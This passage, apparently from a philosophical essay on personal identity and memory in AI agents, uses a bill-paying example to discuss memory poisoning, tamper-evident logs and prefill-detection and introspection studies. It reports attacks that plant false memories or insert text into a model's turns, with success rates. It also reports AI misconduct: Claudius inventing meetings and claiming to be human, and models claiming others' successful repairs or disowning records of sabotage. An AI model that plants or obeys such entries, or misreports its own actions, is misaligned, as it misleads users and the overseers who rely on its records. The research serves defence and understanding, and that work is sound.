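These divisions are not absolute, because further training can move information from a store into the weights (Yoshizawa and Kanai, *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, 2026).

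Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its bills, and on 4 March the agent pays a roofer £2,000. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a record of an event like this could enter the agent's memory store. Someone might tell the agent to save it, or the agent might have standing instructions to save anything useful. The software might summarise a conversation that has grown too long. Some agents also turn a task they have just completed into a reusable procedure. Unless someone dictates the entry, the model decides what to write, so the entry is an account of the session and may leave things out.

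In May the owner asks whether anyone has paid the roofer. Some systems put the whole store into the context at the start of every session. Others search for entries that resemble the question, or use a second model to select the relevant ones. Either way, the model receives the entry as text and replies that it paid the roofer on 4 March.

Whether reading such an entry is remembering or more like consulting a diary is disputed, so the argument here holds only if the entry is treated as an apparent memory. The standard for a suitable cause must then be different, because the one that excludes a man who reads his own note about a forgotten event would also exclude every entry in a memory store. For an agent, a suitable cause has to be the ordinary route, in which the system that acted writes the entry from its own session and that entry, or an exact copy, later reaches the context.

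### Four tests and five cases

Imagine that the entry reads "On 4 March I paid the roofer £2,000." We can ask four questions about it:

1. Occurrence: did the payment happen?
2. Authorship: did this agent make it?
3. Cause: did the payment produce the entry by the ordinary route?
4. Integrity: has the entry stayed the same since it was first written?

Checking occurrence and authorship together tests whether the entry is true, and checking its cause tests whether it meets the causal condition. Integrity matters less in debates about human memory because people partly reconstruct their memories each time they recall them, whereas a file can stay the same for years.

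The entry could be faulty in at least five ways. An outsider might have inserted it into the store when nobody had paid the roofer. The firm's other agent might have made the payment, and the software might have credited it to this one. A previous assistant might have made the payment, and the owner might have imported its records when switching to this one. The company that operates the agent might have changed the amount to £200. Or the store might have lost the entry in a crash, and the firm's accountant, who saw the payment go out, might have typed in a replacement.

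| Case | Occurrence | Authorship | Cause | Integrity | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider inserts a false entry | No | No | No | Yes | Implanted memory; delusion if correction does not last |
| The software credits another agent's act to this one | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Quasi-memory that the person takes for memory |
| A user imports another assistant's records | Yes | No | Yes for a full transcript; indirect for a summary | Yes for a transcript; no for a summary | Quasi-memory for a transcript; learning from a letter for a summary |
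| The operator rewrites a true entry | Yes, but not as described | Yes | In part | No | Distorted memory |
| Someone else's account replaces a lost entry | Yes | Yes | Only through that account | No, the original is gone | Relearning |

The inserted entry is intact, so integrity alone proves little. The entry resembles the false memory of a theft that an interviewer implanted in a student. To count as a delusion, it would also have to resist contrary evidence. The agent may well accept that nobody paid the roofer if it is shown a bank statement. But if the correction stays in that conversation and nobody changes the store, the agent will start the next session with the same mistake. Similarly, Debra Shelden's description of the murder scene in Beatrice kept coming back to her after she had learned that she was not there.

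When the software records one agent's payment under another agent's name, only the name is wrong. The payment was real and led to the entry, so the entry meets the conditions for quasi-memory, which don't specify whose past it was. The second agent is in the position Jane would have been in if her surgeons had told her nothing. If the software had recorded the right name and someone had changed it afterwards, the entry would also fail the integrity test.

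Like the servant's theft in Sully's story of the scarf-pin, the altered amount is an addition to the memory of a real event. We can assess each part of the entry separately, since the date and the roofer's name still come from the payment and the £200 figure comes from the operator. An operator who changed all three would have created a false entry in an old file.

Even if the accountant's replacement matches the lost entry word for word, the agent would be in Kent's position after Gray told him about his own accident. It would have a true but secondhand account of something it did. An entry restored from a backup passes all four tests, because the backup is a copy of what the agent's own session produced. The distinction matters if the accountant misread the amount or wanted to hide something, though it may seem pedantic to an owner who only wants to know about the roofer.

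In the human case, asking who did the act seemed to make the memory theory circular. With an AI agent, engineers can often tell who acted from the bank's records and the program's login details, without relying on the memory store. But they first have to decide whether "this agent" means the model, the running program, or the program together with its store. If the firm's two agents run on the same model, a payment by either is a payment by that model, and the misattributed entry is false only if the two agents count as different systems.

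### Moving memories between assistants

Claude, Anthropic's commercial AI assistant, can already import records from a rival assistant. According to the help page *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the user pastes a prepared request into the old assistant, asking it to list every memory it has stored about them, with dates and in the user's own words where possible. The user then pastes the answer into Claude, which extracts the key information and stores it as separate entries. Anthropic describes the feature as experimental and warns that Claude may not keep personal details unrelated to work.

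Google offers a similar import for its assistant, Gemini. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom can also upload their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude and continue those chats in Gemini. Google promotes the transfer in *ICYMI* (2026), a notice from 19 November. Anthropic promises on its sales page, *Switch to Claude without starting over*, that "your first conversation feels like your hundredth".

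Most of what users move this way is information about themselves, such as their job or the programming languages they use, and it makes little difference which assistant learned it first. But Anthropic's prepared request also covers corrections the user has made to the old assistant's behaviour. If the old assistant once paid a roofer twice and the user told it always to check for duplicates, the new assistant could receive an entry that reads "You paid the roofer twice and I corrected you." If it treated the entry as part of its own past, it would apologise for a mistake made by another company's assistant.

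A list of memories contains the old assistant's description of what it had stored, and Claude then selects from that description. Oliver Sacks similarly acquired his picture of the falling bomb from a description in his brother's letter. A full transcript preserves the actual words of the conversation, so it is closer to the memory traces that surgeons copied from Paul to Jane. Gemini marks imported chats with an icon, which lets users see where each one came from. To prevent misattribution, the model would also have to receive this information whenever it read the chat.

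### How often false entries get in and have an effect

Security researchers use the term "memory poisoning" for planting false or harmful material in an agent's memory store. Three studies from 2026 measured how often it works, and all three distinguished getting the material into the store from affecting what the agent later does.

Dash and colleagues tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the same language model. Across several kinds of attack, planted material entered OpenClaw's memory store in 34 per cent of attempts and HERMES's in 67 per cent. Of the entries that got in, 17 per cent influenced a later session in OpenClaw and 65 per cent in HERMES. The researchers attribute the gap to HERMES saving material more freely and putting its store into every new session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves entries only when the agent searches for them.

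One especially relevant kind of attack used invented records of past tasks that had supposedly gone well. OpenClaw stored 32 per cent of these records and HERMES stored 73 per cent. About 12 per cent of the records stored by OpenClaw, and 35 per cent of those stored by HERMES, then influenced a later session. Multiplying the two rates for each system shows that OpenClaw followed the precedent of an invented task in about 4 per cent of attempts, and HERMES in about 26 per cent.

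In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories about users in assistants built on six models. When the assistant controlled its own memory store, their strongest attack planted false preferences and beliefs in 64 per cent of attempts on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 99.8 per cent on GPT-5.5. False memories designed to make an agent take some action were planted less often, at rates from 6.5 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97 per cent on GPT-5.4. Attacks that had succeeded in the laboratory worked in 24 of 25 attempts on the live websites of both ChatGPT and Claude.

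The system retrieved the stored false memories at least 90 per cent of the time when a later request concerned the same subject, and 3 to 18 per cent of the time when the request was unrelated. Agents with a relevant false memory in their context did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of tests, depending on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried telling the models more firmly not to store memories from outside documents. The best instructions stopped the attack completely on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But when the researchers adapted the attack, it planted false preferences and beliefs in Kimi-K2.6 in 65 per cent of attempts despite the instructions.

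The same model can produce different results with a different memory system. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five systems by placing one harmful instruction in material that an agent read during its first task, then following the agent through many later tasks. Four of the systems stored at least part of the instruction in at least about 98 per cent of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61 per cent, possibly because it extracts separate facts from a session and drops much of the rest. Agents carried out the instruction in 8 to 21 per cent of later tasks, and in 9 to 46 per cent after the researchers refined its wording for each system.

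Agents did not always retrieve a stored instruction. In one banking run, a system called Graphiti kept the planted text word for word, but its search returned a list of facts that omitted it. Agents were also less likely to follow the instruction when Yang and colleagues first filled the stores with about fifty ordinary conversations, doing so in at most 5 per cent of later tasks.

These rates are higher than the roughly 30 per cent that researchers found for implanted memories in people, usually after several interviews, but the two sets of figures measure different things. Psychologists judged from a transcript whether someone seemed to remember, while computer scientists could inspect the store directly. An entry in the store becomes an apparent memory only when the model reads it as part of its past. Most of the planted material in the latter two studies also concerned users' preferences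 or instructions, not the agent's own actions. Whether a model can notice that somebody has inserted text into its record is a separate question.

Yang and colleagues also found that planted material could spread. An agent that acts on a false entry may store a record of what it did and later retrieve that record along with the false one. Suppose the payment agent sends money to a fraudster because an invented entry describes an earlier payment to the same account. The new entry, "I paid this account on 9 June", is true, was produced by the payment it describes, and has not been altered. Similarly, George IV could genuinely remember telling Wellington about the charge.

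An agent that checked only whether its entries were true would therefore find nothing wrong with the June entry. To discover the problem, it would need to know where the entry it had acted on came from. Dash and colleagues report that current systems cannot reliably track this. They recommend recording each entry's source so that the software can give less weight to entries from untrusted sources or ignore them. This would resemble source monitoring in people.

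### What a tamper-evident log can show

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. It works like a fingerprint, since changing a single digit of the data produces a different string. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that uses hashes to reveal later edits. Each entry contains its number in the sequence, its content, the hash of the entry before it, and a hash of its own:

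hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, content of entry *n*)

Here H is the hash function. To check the log, a program recomputes every hash from the beginning and reports the first one that does not match.

Suppose the roofer's payment is entry 41 and the operator changes £2,000 to £200. The hash stored with entry 41 no longer matches its content. The operator can replace that hash with a new one, but entry 42 still contains the old one. Updating entry 42 changes its hash, so entry 43 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. An operator who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash from entry 41 onwards. This can be detected only if somebody outside the company kept an earlier hash that covered the original payment.

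Deleting the end of the log is easier, because no later entry remains that could be inconsistent with the change. *CATP* (2026) reports a test on a log of 600 entries. The log still passed its own check when cut to 550 or 350 entries. An auditor who had kept a hash covering the first 400 entries could detect the cut to 350 but not the cut to 550.

A valid chain of hashes does not show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, because the function computes a hash from any text it receives, true or false. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with aider, a program that uses a language model to write code. They made aider falsify its own log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain of hashes passed its check in all 28 runs.

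The same limit applies to the name on an entry. If the software attributes the roofer's payment to the wrong agent and then computes the hash, the chain will protect the wrong name from later changes just as it would have protected the right one. Some designers also store hashes on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) acknowledges that even this does not automatically prove who wrote a record or whether it is truthful.

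Logs can also omit some of an agent's acts. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) presents a system that protects the events it records but explicitly does not guarantee that it receives every event. Such omissions can occur without dishonesty. Dai and colleagues found that an unmodified coding agent, SWE-agent, left some of the model's attempted actions out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. It had rejected the replies containing those actions and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

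Careful reading does not reliably expose such faults. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, a panel of human readers flagged only 37 per cent of the altered records, along with 10 per cent of the unaltered ones. The researchers had much better results when they compared the agent software's log with a separate ledger of the messages between the model and the software, because the software did not write the ledger. In one set of tests, this comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

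A second record may show that an act happened without showing who did it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent's log contains three emails and passes its hash check, but the company's mail server shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the sender remains unknown until another record identifies the program that sent the message.

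Chained hashes also suit a log better than a memory store, because a log should stay unchanged. Many memory stores routinely merge and summarise old entries, and each summary would look like tampering. A more practical arrangement would let the store change but link each entry to the log lines it came from. Anyone who doubted that the agent had paid the roofer could then follow the link and compare the log with the bank's records.

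### Who answers for a logged act

Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that memory is only more context. When a model receives its earlier conversations, they say, the model itself stays the same and the prompts "merely carry forward relevant text". Any appearance of a lasting agent depends on how somebody has selected, summarised or edited that text. They also argue that an agent needs at least some continuity over time for anyone to hold it accountable.

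If they are right, nothing in the system may last long enough to be responsible for paying the roofer. Responsibility would fall on the people and companies that deployed the system and controlled its records. A false entry would then be bad input, like a forged invoice, and would raise no puzzle about identity.

This is a sensible way to assign responsibility today, but the argument about identity is weaker. The model may stay the same while the larger system, which includes the store, changes with each task. Martin and Deutscher's imaginary creatures could remember with traces kept in metal boxes, so keeping the record outside the model does not by itself rule out a continuing agent. Perrier and Bennett's stronger point is that other people can easily rearrange the record.

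Yoshizawa and Kanai think that a memory store can carry an agent's individual history. Two agents may have the same personality but different memories, and an agent may keep its history when its owner moves it to a new model. On their account, a system is continuous with an earlier one if it treats the earlier one's experiences and commitments as its own and uses them in its decisions, so a store that it never uses does not make it continuous.

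We could then attribute the payment to the agent that has kept and used the record of it. But Yoshizawa and Kanai also say that how the record came about does not matter. If an agent starts with a fictional history, they count those memories as part of its self, "even though the events never occurred". They expect an agent whose history someone else has reworded to behave like one with a copy of the original, and they propose an experiment to test this. In the roofer's case, the accountant's replacement entry would then do as well as the lost one.

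As an account of who did what, this would repeat the error of the apparent-memory criterion. The owner could make the new assistant the author of a double payment by importing the old assistant's records, and two assistants that imported the same records would both be the author. Yoshizawa and Kanai avoid this absurdity because they do not claim to settle whether one system is literally the same as another. Their theory comes closer to answering Schechtman's characterisation question, about what sort of self an agent now has. It may help predict whether an agent will honour a promise it finds in its store, but a court could not use it to determine which agent made the promise.

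Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, is more worried about losing the memory store. Menon argues that current agents keep their identity in one store, so corrupting or deleting that store destroys the identity. People are more resilient, because a man who cannot form new memories still has his skills, feelings and relationships. Menon therefore proposes spreading an agent's identity over several files, including separate ones for its character and its procedures. Menon uses "identity" to mean that the agent keeps responding in similar ways, not that anything experiences the passage from one session to the next.

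Similarity of this kind is a poor guide to responsibility. An operator could wipe the store after a disastrous payment, and the agent might then respond so differently that it no longer counted as the same one. If responsibility depended on similarity, nobody would have to answer for the payment, which would benefit the operator. Changing £2,000 to £200 in one old entry might hardly affect the agent's behaviour, but the entry would misstate what the agent had done. Locke's human court could punish the drunkard on proof of what he did, whatever he remembered, and that rule works better here than a test of similarity.

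Zhao and colleagues stress that checking an act against a stated policy does not by itself decide who is legally liable, and that a logged approval does not show what the approver understood. In the case of the fraudster's account, an accurate log would show that the agent sent the money in June. But most of the blame would belong to whoever planted the earlier entry, and perhaps some to a developer who let the agent store it without checking its source.

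## How AI models judge what they did in the past

In the spring of 2025, an AI agent nicknamed Claudius, which used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published that June, reports that Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, the company that helped to run the experiment. A real employee of the company pointed out that Sarah did not exist. Overnight, Claudius wrote that it had "visited 742 Evergreen Terrace", the home of the cartoon family in *The Simpsons*, in person to sign its first contract with Andon Labs.

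AI researchers call invented statements like this hallucinations, but the episode also resembles confabulation. The journalist Frank Landymore reports that an Andon co-founder had just told Claudius that it had imagined a phone call and that the company had no main office. Claudius replied with the story of the visit, much as the brain-damaged patient Henry defended one false answer with another. Nobody made the visit, so even under the apparent-memory criterion, there is no earlier person who could be Claudius.

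The next morning Claudius offered to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which security staff told it that, as an April Fool's joke, someone had modified it to believe it was a person. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff and stopped claiming to be human.

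A false entry can therefore get into an agent's notes without an attacker putting it there. Anyone who checked the notes to learn how Claudius recovered would have read a clear account of a meeting that never happened. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, and we can't judge how common such claims are from a single case involving an old model.

### Noticing words that someone else inserted

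People could reject the claimed visit to Evergreen Terrace without an investigation, but a model's statements about its own earlier messages are harder to judge. A chat model's context includes its earlier turns, and whoever controls the software can write text into them. Researchers call such text a prefill. The context then attributes words to the model that it did not generate in that conversation.

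Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice. They used GPT-5 to write 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as tea or coffee, and put each question to a model in seven wordings. They kept only the questions on which the model chose the same option all seven times, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. They could then insert text that argued for the option the model never chose. If it always preferred indie games to blockbusters, for example, they could insert praise of blockbusters in three places:

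1. in its reasoning, as the start of a train of thought that broke off in mid-sentence;
2. in its answer, as roughly the first 25 words;
3. in an earlier turn, as a complete reply, after which the user asked for one final answer.

The researchers measured detection by asking the model afterwards whether all the words in its turns were its own. It could answer "me" or "not me". They measured resistance by checking whether its final answer went back to its usual preference.

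Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged untampered text as tampered, but it missed most of the insertions. Wang and colleagues report that its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on tampered and untampered text, was 55 to 68 per cent, depending on where the text was inserted. Guessing would score 50 per cent. A model that catches 35 per cent of insertions and has no false positives scores (35 + 100) / 2 = 67.5 per cent, even though it misses about two-thirds of the insertions. Four of the other seven models in the experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3, detected almost none of the insertions.

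These figures come from asking Claude for an immediate answer. When Claude could reason first, its balanced accuracy on insertions in its reasoning reached 96 per cent, but most of those detections relied on the easy clue that the reasoning was visible to the user. The researchers had to place it there, and Claude rarely shows its reasoning when someone asks a casual question.

### Why detection and resistance came apart

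One might expect a model to reject an inserted opinion because it has noticed that the opinion is not its own. Often Claude Opus 4.5 did only one of the two:

| Place of the insertion | Flagged as "not me" | Flagged, but followed anyway | Resisted, but not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Claude's detection of inserted text depended mainly on style. When another model reworded the text without changing its argument, the odds that Claude would flag it rose almost fivefold, with no clear effect on resistance. Resistance depended on content, with odds about 32 times as high when the text argued against Claude's usual preference as when it agreed with that preference. The same difference in content less than doubled the odds that Claude would flag the text.

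Further experiments confirmed that style matters. When the researchers gave the writer of the insertions five of Claude's ordinary answers to imitate, detection fell to 6 per cent for insertions in the reasoning and to zero for those in the other two places. When they turned the insertions into pirate dialect, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 93 per cent of them, but DeepSeek V3 accepted almost all of them as its own.

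When a model rejects an answer inserted into its earlier turns without detecting the insertion, it looks like it has changed its mind. A person who recommends blockbusters and then says "Honestly? Indie games" has not denied making the first recommendation. Claude sometimes also took the blame for the inserted text. In a set of questions about ethics and AI behaviour, an inserted turn had Claude condemning someone for waking a niece in time for school. Claude reversed the verdict and added, "My first response was overthinking it to an absurd degree."

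On these more serious questions, Claude resisted 87 per cent of the insertions in its reasoning, compared with 49 per cent on the harmless ones, but its balanced accuracy fell from 67 to 53 per cent. It objected to the inserted views but treated them as its own mistakes or blamed the question. Like the suspects who came to accept that they had committed a crime, Claude accepted that it had done something because the people questioning it said so, although in Claude's case the false evidence was in its own transcript.

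### Claiming successful work and disowning one's own

Wang and colleagues also showed models full records of longer tasks, including repairs to faulty software, and asked whether they had produced them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim repairs that had worked than repairs that had failed. When shown a record in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had found and fixed a fault, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "me" and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." This is closer to George IV's case than Claudius's visit was, because the deed was real and somebody else had done it. The apparent-memory criterion would imply that Gemini was the same individual as the Claude model that made the repair.

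The researchers suggest that models may confuse who did the work with who deserves credit for it. A successful repair fits what a model has learned about its own competence, so the model may judge the repair more likely to be its own work.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake, answering "not me" about almost every software record, including most of its own successful repairs. Wang and colleagues do not establish why, but its balanced accuracy rose from 54 per cent with the basic question to 86 per cent with a version that explained how prefills work and listed signs to look for. The model could apparently tell many of the records apart, though its answers to the basic question seldom showed this.

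The word "you" in the question is also ambiguous. The researchers had reloaded every record from a log, so even Claude's own repairs came from an earlier run of the model. Claude should have answered "me" if "you" means the model, but "not me" is defensible if "you" means the program running when the question arrived. The experiment on preferences has a similar ambiguity. For the results in the table above, the tested model had itself written the inserted text, in a separate session where the researchers told it to argue for a given option. "Not me" still counted as correct because the text did not come from the current conversation.

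Models may also disown a record because of what it shows. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88 per cent of records in which an AI agent did something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research. The researchers had no comparable records of Claude's own misconduct, so they could not tell whether it had recognised that the records were another agent's or would have disowned any misconduct, including its own.

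A model can give a correct answer based on incidental evidence. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly disowned a record of an email sent on a user's behalf, but it cited a hidden string of characters as evidence. The testing software had added such strings when it reloaded messages written by GPT-5.2. Claude could use them to infer something about how the record had reached it, but not whether the message was typical of its own work.

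Models seldom mention tampering unless asked about it. In a further test, the researchers took 198 existing conversations, replaced one of the assistant's turns in each, and gave them to 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at rating how likely it was that someone had tampered with a turn. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1 per cent of its replies. The original turns came from public collections of conversations, so the models had to detect a change of author rather than recognise their own writing.

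### Changing what a model seems to have intended

All these tests change only the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the model's internal state instead. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Lindsey found the pattern of activations associated with a concept, then added that pattern to the model's activations while it was working on something else.

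In one experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude Opus 4.1's turn where it made no sense. In the next turn, Claude said the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the pattern for bread to Claude's activations at a point before the inserted word. This time Claude accepted "bread" as what it had meant to say. Lindsey concludes that Claude used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was intentional.

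This is better evidence of something like memory than a model's remarks about its own style. Lindsey counts an introspective report as genuine only if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. Bernecker set a similar condition for remembering, and Claude's judgment about "bread" appears to meet it. But the experiment also produced a false memory of an intention. Claude had not intended to say "bread" until Lindsey altered its activations, and it could not tell that he had altered them.

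Lindsey stresses that such abilities are unreliable. When he told Claude Opus 4.1 that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one, it detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time, even with the best settings. It also described how the injected thought felt, but he warns that these descriptions may be confabulated. He did not show that the model forms a separate representation of its own state, and he acknowledges that the mechanism could be shallow.

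In later work on the mechanism, *Dissociating direct access from inference in AI introspection*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) try to separate a model's access to its own states from its guesses about them. The difference matters for the bread experiment, because Claude might have consulted a trace of its intention, or the added pattern might only have made "bread" seem a less surprising thing to have said. *Latent Introspection* (2026) further investigates whether models can detect concepts injected earlier. Wang and colleagues worry that a model that notices inserted text may behave differently because of it, distorting introspection experiments that use prefills.

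Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found signs that models recognise their own text even when nobody asks them about it. They measured entropy, which shows how undecided a model is about the next piece of text:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to each possible continuation, and the sum runs over all of them. The entropy H is 0 if one continuation has probability 1, and about 0.69 if two each have probability 0.5. The researchers had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model all of the answers to read. Each model's entropy was lower on its own answers than on any other model's. A version of Llama-3.1-70B that had not yet been trained as an assistant showed no such difference.

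A model seems to recognize its own text partly because it finds that text unsurprising. The researchers found activations that track how surprising the latest piece of text is, and altering them could raise or lower the model's entropy. This recognition might fail if another author wrote just what the model expected, much as Claude stopped flagging insertions when they successfully imitated its style.

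Llama-3.1-70B used a different mechanism when asked directly whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. Given the prompt "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", the model selects a food before it writes anything, and its stored representation of the user's message contains this plan. When the researchers made its answer begin with "Haggis is", the model usually reported the insertion. It stopped doing so when they replaced the stored representation with one from a prompt that had asked about haggis.

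The researchers could also produce the reverse error. They let the model choose its own food, then replaced its stored plan with one for haggis, and it wrongly reported that someone had inserted its answer. This happened with all eight subjects they tried. It worked even when they replaced the plan after the answer was complete, just before the model judged whether the answer was its own. So the model compared its answer with a plan that someone could alter later, and altering it could make the model deny writing its own answer or claim one that someone else had inserted. These experiments used simple prompts and a model well behind the best available in 2026.

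### Two histories behind one profile

An agent with a long history may face questions that its public profile can't answer. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two versions of an agent called Mara. Both are thirty-year-old software engineers from Montana with the same education, hobbies and personality. One spent her twenties building robots in Seattle and has never been to Asia, while the other lived in Kyoto for three years. If asked where she found the best matcha near the Kamo River, the second Mara should name the place in her records. The first should say that she never lived in Japan, even though the underlying model has enough information about Kyoto to invent a plausible tea shop.

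He and Yu prove a limit on how well an agent can do if it has only the profile. Suppose that no answer is right for both Maras. Let *a* be the probability that the agent gives an answer that is right for the first Mara, and *b* the probability that it gives one that is right for the second. The agent receives the same profile and the same question in both cases, so *a* and *b* describe the same set of possible replies. Since no reply counts towards both:

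*a* + *b* ≤ 1, so the average (*a* + *b*) / 2 ≤ 1/2

With *m* histories behind one profile, the probabilities still add up to at most 1, so their average is at most 1/*m*. A more capable model cannot exceed this limit, because the profile does not contain the information needed to distinguish the histories. The limit no longer applies if the agent receives any other information that distinguishes them.

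A pilot of the test used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, newer models than those in the prefill study. Given only a profile, both scored 0 per cent at giving answers that fitted the assigned history and not the other one. Given recorded histories, they scored between 87.5 and 100 per cent, depending on how they received the records. The pilot was tiny, with two pairs of histories and 22 questions, of which only ten counted towards these scores.

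Nearly all the failed answers matched neither history. A sensible reply that the agent had no record of the matter could fail this way because it would not supply the fact the test required, so the score of zero does not mean that the models kept inventing memories. The theorem allows scores up to 50 per cent and does not predict zero.

Good records did not prevent every false claim. Even with exactly the relevant evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave in to pressure and confirmed that it had attended a genetics symposium in Chicago that never took place. Claude Opus 5 explained some biochemistry that its character had never learned and claimed medical and doctoral training. A rule proposed by He and Yu should help with the first kind of error. If a user tells an agent that it grew up in Paris, the agent's records should attribute the claim to the user rather than present it as fact. Wellington made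 the same distinction in his reply to George IV.

The test cannot show that an agent did what its history describes, because the histories are fictional. If two agents received the same history, both could pass, just as two people could seem to remember the same murder. An agent with a forged history could pass too. Passing does not establish a unique identity, as He and Yu accept. The test measures whether an agent keeps to the records it has, which is useful only if someone has already checked that those records are the right ones.

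### How far to trust a model's answer

Asking a model whether it did something can still provide evidence. Suppose we take 200 of Claude Opus 4.5's answers and insert a false opening into half of them. At the rates in the preference experiment, it would respond "not me" to about 35 of the tampered answers and none of the others, so every "not me" would be right. It would respond "me" to the other 165 and be right about 100 of them, or 61 per cent. If the insertions were in an earlier turn, "me" would be right only about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

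These figures would be misleading if applied to other models or types of record. Claude Opus 4.6 answers "not me" about most of its own software repairs, so that answer is very weak evidence that it didn't make a repair. With the basic wording of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent on software records but only 52 per cent on ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 scored 41 per cent on software records and 74 per cent on chats. The study tested no model newer than Claude Opus 4.6, and later models may behave differently.

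Unlike a detective questioning a suspect, researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times about work whose author they know, and measure how often its answers are wrong. But they would have to measure the error rate for the particular model, task and wording, and they would need independent records of who did what.

The errors cause the most trouble when responsibility is at stake. If the small firm pays the roofer twice, its payment agent might deny making the second payment because it was a mistake, or apologise for it when another agent made it. Either way, the owner would have to check the bank's records and the log.
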